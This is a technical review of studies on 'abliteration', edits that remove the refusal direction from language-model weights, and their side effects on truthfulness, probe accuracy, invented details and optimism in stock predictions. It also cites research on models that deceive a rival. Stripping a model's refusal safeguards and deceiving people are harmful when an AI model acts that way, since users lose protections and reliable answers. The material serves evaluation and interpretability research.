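The loss exceeded that of any of Arditi's thirteen models, although Qwen3.5-27B is larger than nine of them. The pattern by size may not hold for newer models. Abliterlitics reports a loss of 14.3 points for one edited version of Gemma 4 12B.

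### Whether the loss comes from the scoring

The third post examines whether an edited model has lost knowledge or only answers differently. It covers careful edits of Qwen3.5-27B, Llama-3.1-8B, Yi-1.5-9B and Gemma-2-9B. Before interpreting the drop in TruthfulQA scores, the researcher checked two ways the scoring itself might have caused it.

The first is a flaw in the multiple-choice options. For a question about staring at your reflection in a lake, two options say that you will fall in and another says that you will drown. These imply one another, so none of them can be the only right answer. Tricks like this make it possible to get about two-thirds of the answers right without seeing the questions. The researcher therefore used a version that pairs the best true answer with the best false one, which left 790 usable questions.

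The post's claim that nobody can game this version is too strong. It also reports that always choosing the shorter of the two answers scores about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing, so length is still a clue to the correct answer. But both models had the same clues, which would explain a fall in score only if the edit had changed how much the model relied on them.

The second check concerns style. False answers are often catchy, like the claim that swallowed gum takes seven years to digest, and an edit might simply make a model prefer familiar phrases. To test this, the researcher calculated a margin for each question:

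margin = average log-probability per token of the true answer − the same average for the false answer

If the margin falls from +0.30 to +0.10, the model still scores the true answer higher, but by less. The researcher then fitted the change in margin to differences between the two answers in length, word frequency and fluency (as scored by GPT-2, an older language model). The third column below gives the estimated change for two answers that match on all three.

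| Model | Change in margin, nats per token | Change after controlling for style | True answer preferred, before and after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.113 | −0.120 | 49.9%, 46.3% | 0.0005 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.082 | −0.083 | 43.9%, 42.4% | 0.065 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −0.016 | −0.008 | 45.6%, 44.6% | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.015 | −0.013 | 52.3%, 51.7% | 0.33 |

Style explained at most 3% of the variation between questions, and controlling for it hardly changed the estimates for Qwen and Llama. This is good evidence against a simple preference for fluent text, but weaker evidence against a preference for well-known sayings, because GPT-2's fluency score may not capture how often people repeat a particular myth.

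The last two columns use one of four scoring variants. Llama's score dropped significantly in the other three, by 1.5 to 2.7 points, and Qwen's dropped significantly in all four. Yi and Gemma had no significant drop in any. Three of the models are nearly the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between models. Gemma's result is also disputed, because Wollschläger and colleagues found an 8.3-point loss on the original multiple-choice version.

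### What a linear probe can show

To look for the knowledge itself, the researcher used a linear probe. The probe multiplies each number in a model's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, it labels the statement true. Training adjusts the weights until the labels are mostly right, and a fair test uses statements that were not in the training set. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the model's answers gives four possible results:

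| Probe accuracy after the edit | Answers after the edit | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | No effect on this knowledge |
| Unchanged | Worse | The information remains, but the model doesn't act on it |
| Worse | Worse | The information may be gone, or in a form the probe can't read |
| Worse | Unchanged | The model didn't depend on what the probe was reading |

Qwen's results matched the second row. The probe's accuracy was 87.3% before the edit and 86.7% after, an insignificant change, while the share of true answers fell from 49.9% to 46.3%. The post reports that the probe's accuracy was also stable in the other three models, but doesn't give their figures. It concludes that the edited Qwen and Llama models still encode the truth but give true answers less often.

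The standard objection to probes is that they can find information the model doesn't use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this to training the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success shows only a correlation. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also says that probes can pick up on activations with no causal link to the output.

This objection matters even though the post claims that the edited model leaves the information unused, because it also matters whether the original model used it. If Qwen stores several traces of whether a statement is true and relies on only one of them when it answers, an edit could destroy that trace while the probe reads another. Probe accuracy would then hold steady even though the model had lost the information it relied on.

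A control task addresses a related problem, that a probe may memorise its training examples. Belinkov describes a method by Hewitt and Liang in which researchers train a second probe on random labels:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scored 87% on truth and 52% on random labels, its selectivity would be 35 points, and most of its success would come from the model's activations. If it scored 80% on random labels, the 87% would mean little. Linear probes tend to have high selectivity, but Belinkov notes that even a randomly altered network often contains enough information for a probe to succeed. A classifier that uses only the words of the statement is therefore a useful baseline.

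The post reports neither control. It tested the probe on held-out statements, which guards against memorisation, and its other checks concern the model's answers. It also doesn't test whether the models use the information the probe finds. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests this by removing a property from the activations and measuring how much the model's performance on its main task drops. If removing the probe's truth direction from the original Qwen left its TruthfulQA answers unchanged, the probe's steady accuracy would do little to explain why the edit changed those answers.

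A probe trained to detect truth may instead have learned something that coincides with truth in its training data. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studied models that had to give true answers to an ally but could deceive a rival. On the ally examples, "true" and "the answer the model is supposed to give" had identical labels, so training on those examples alone could not separate the two. Probes trained on ally examples alone and on a mixture of ally and rival examples had nearly the same direction in early layers but diverged in later ones, with cosine similarity falling to between 0.53 and 0.59 at the last layer. Similarly, a probe trained on plain facts could learn to detect what people commonly say. It would then be least reliable on TruthfulQA, where what people commonly say is false.

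The statistics also leave room for doubt. A significant change in answers and an insignificant change in the probe's accuracy don't by themselves show that the two changes differ. If the probe's accuracy came from 790 statements, its standard error would be about 1.2 points, so a real drop of one or two points could have gone undetected. A more direct test would check whether the probe still picked the true answer on only the questions where Qwen switched from the true answer to the false one. The probe's average accuracy over all statements could stay high even if it failed on those questions.

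### Whether truth and refusal share a direction

Qwen and Llama lost truthfulness, but Yi and Gemma did not. The researcher's leading explanation is that the refusal and truth directions overlap more in some models. The post did not measure that overlap, and its probe results do not fit the explanation well, because removing an overlapping direction should weaken the truth signal and make the probe less accurate. The overlap could still matter if it was small, or if the probe found enough information in other directions.

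*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers some indirect evidence. It tested how well activations predicted whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, compared with the wording of the question alone. The first version of the test counted refusals as wrong answers, so a probe could succeed just by detecting an upcoming refusal. This was a serious problem for Llama 3.2 3B, which refused 62.9% of the questions in one dataset, compared with 1.7% for a Qwen3 model.

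When the study left out refusals, a probe could still separate correct from incorrect answers in Llama. A probe for refusal beat the wording baseline by 18 and 25 percentage points on two datasets. Llama therefore had separately detectable signals for correctness and refusal, whereas the evidence for separate signals in Qwen3 was weaker. This difference is consistent with the larger TruthfulQA loss in Qwen3.5, but these are different models of very different sizes, and signals that a probe can separate may still overlap.

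### When the model writes its own answers

Choosing between two prepared answers is unlike ordinary use, so the researcher also had the original and edited versions of Qwen, Llama and Gemma write their own answers to all 790 questions. The researcher wrote the predictions and analysis plan in advance, with Gemma as the control because it had shown no loss earlier. A language model judged whether each answer asserted anything false, without being shown which version had produced it. An answer counted as false only if a second, stronger judge agreed.

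| Model | Answers with a falsehood, original | Answers with a falsehood, edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.6% | 30.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31.5% | 30.8% |

For Qwen, 115 answers went from truthful to false and 20 went the other way, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Llama's increase in false answers was also significant, but Gemma's small decrease was not. The judges agreed only moderately with human labels (a kappa of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the percentages are uncertain. The difference between two versions of one model is more reliable, since the same judges marked both.

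This is the strongest evidence in the series that the edit makes some models less truthful in practice. The researcher's claim that the written answers and the forced choices reflect a single change is less well supported, because much of Qwen's increase came from invented details attached to otherwise correct answers, which is a different kind of error from repeating a popular myth. For example, when asked who composed the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", the original model answered that the composer was unknown, while the edited version confidently named the wrong person.

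Longer answers could explain part of the increase, because one false statement is enough to fail an answer. If 4% of a model's statements are false, about 18% of its five-statement answers and 31% of its nine-statement answers will contain a false statement. The post doesn't report answer lengths. Fewer refusals could also contribute, because a refusal contains no false statements. Counting the statements in each answer and excluding questions that the original model refused would show how much these two factors matter.

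The researcher ruled out one other explanation, that the edit makes the model's output more random. Each model always output its most likely token, and the edited models' uncertainty over the next token stayed within a few percent of the originals'.

If the edited Qwen model has only become more likely to guess, a prompt might reverse the change. An evaluator could repeat the 790 questions with an instruction telling both versions to say when they are unsure. If the edited version's rate of falsehoods fell to the original's, its knowledge would be intact and the edit would have changed only its tendency to guess. If a large gap remained under several such prompts, lost capability would be more likely.

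### Why KL missed the change

The KL of 0.034 for the careful Qwen edit was measured on ordinary harmless requests, none of which resemble TruthfulQA, so it was unlikely to reveal the loss. Across the thirteen models in Arditi's tables, the Spearman correlation between KL and change in TruthfulQA score is −0.20, far too weak to distinguish from chance.

The post also argues that KL would stay small even on TruthfulQA questions, because the model's answers to many of them are close calls that can flip with almost no divergence. The researcher acknowledges not having measured this.

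The argument holds for a single choice between two options, but the post's own data suggest that a measure covering whole answers would have detected the change. The margin is the difference between the log-probabilities of the true and false answers, so for it to fall by an average of 0.113 nats per token, the average for at least one of the two must have changed by more than 0.05. The median teacher-forced divergence in Young's 2026 study was 0.033 nats per token. That figure comes from different texts and isn't directly comparable, but it suggests that a change of 0.05 would be detectable. The original measure therefore seems to have missed the change because it covered only one token on unrelated prompts, not because it used token probabilities.

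### Economic decisions

TruthfulQA has correct answers, so a change in behaviour can look like a loss of capability. The two are easier to distinguish on a task that hardly anyone can do well. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) asked original and edited models to predict whether each of 60 stocks on the Warsaw exchange would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks. Weekly price movements are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models' predictions more likely reflects inclination than skill.

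The study used two pairs of original and edited models, one based on Gemma-4-26B and the other on Qwen3-30B. Both edits came from the same publisher. Within each pair, both models received the same analysts' notes and the same transcript of a debate about the stock. Each model made every decision five times, for 21,600 decisions in total. The models also had to state their confidence from 0 to 1, list risks, argue against their own decision and name an event that would reverse it. The original models never refused in this study, so the edits had no refusals to remove.

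| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share of "up" predictions | +12.2 pp | +7.4 pp |
| Change in average stated confidence | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words expressing uncertainty, per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 before, 2.73 after | 3.46 before, 1.29 after |

Fafuła had predicted the shift towards optimism. The market's rise over the period can't explain the gap, since both models in a pair received the same evidence and the edited one was also more optimistic in weeks when the market fell. The shift may not be specific to finance, because a general tendency to be positive or agreeable would have the same effect.

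Stated confidence rose in Qwen and fell in Gemma after editing. Fafuła takes this as evidence against the idea that edited models simply speak more freely, which would predict greater confidence in both. But Qwen's confidence rose by 11 points on a 100-point scale, while Gemma's fell by less than one.

Gemma's change looks larger by another of the study's measures: the share of decisions made with confidence of 0.60 or below rose from 16% to 30%. Fafuła chose that threshold after seeing the data, because the planned threshold of 0.45 captured almost no decisions from any model. If the additional 14% of decisions had only moved from 0.65 to 0.60, Gemma's average confidence would have fallen by 0.007, nearly the whole change. The safest reading is that the edit made Qwen clearly more confident and barely changed Gemma's confidence.

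Gemma stated lower confidence, but its decisions were no less consistent. In all four models, 91% to 95% of repeated decisions agreed. Stated confidence could therefore mislead an evaluator about how firmly a model would act.

To check whether the edits had simply made the models worse at following instructions, Fafuła compared how well they kept to the required format:

| Requirement | Gemma, before and after | Qwen, before and after |
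|---|---|---|
| Valid output format | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Between two and four risks | 100%, 97% | 100%, 100% |
| Specific price or level in the reversal event | 95%, 85% | 100%, 100% |

Qwen followed these instructions equally well after the edit, so its greater optimism and confidence did not come from a failure to follow them. Gemma followed them slightly less well. The instructions are easy, so following them doesn't show that other abilities survived. A model's arithmetic or programming could have deteriorated without affecting the format of its stock predictions.

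The predictions can't settle the question, since no model, original or edited, showed any skill at them. The edited Gemma model's optimism could have been mistaken for skill if it had been tested only in rising weeks, when its average return on the larger companies' shares was 0.57%, compared with −0.04% for the original. In falling weeks it lost 0.61%, while the original gained 0.05%.

The study has no random-direction control, so it can't show whether the optimism is related to refusal. A nearly even decision is easy to change, and two models shifting in the same direction is weak evidence of a common effect because it would happen half the time by chance.

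### Two faults that looked like effects of the edit

Fafuła also found two software faults that could have produced false results. An earlier pilot had compared an original model with an edited one, but different programs had compressed the two models to four bits. Low-confidence decisions disappeared in the edited model, which seemed to show that editing removed doubt. The pilot's decisions were also far less stable. When each decision was sampled five times, 45% showed some disagreement, compared with 5% to 9% in the main study. With uncompressed models, the apparent effect on stated confidence reversed for Gemma, and only the decline in words expressing uncertainty remained.

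The second fault was in the main study. A chat template is a small file that sets how the software arranges instructions and messages before the model reads them. The edited Gemma model came with an outdated template, which turned its instructions into a programming-style list with visible codes instead of line breaks. The original model received the same instructions as normal text. Like the attention error that can affect Gemma 2, the template fault changed the model's behaviour independently of the edits to its weights.

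Fafuła found the problem by comparing the prompts and token counts that the two models received. He discarded every decision from the affected model and collected them again with the original model's template. The optimism shift was stronger with the correct template, so the fault had partly hidden the shift instead of creating it. Before any test, evaluators can confirm that both models receive identical tokens for the same question.
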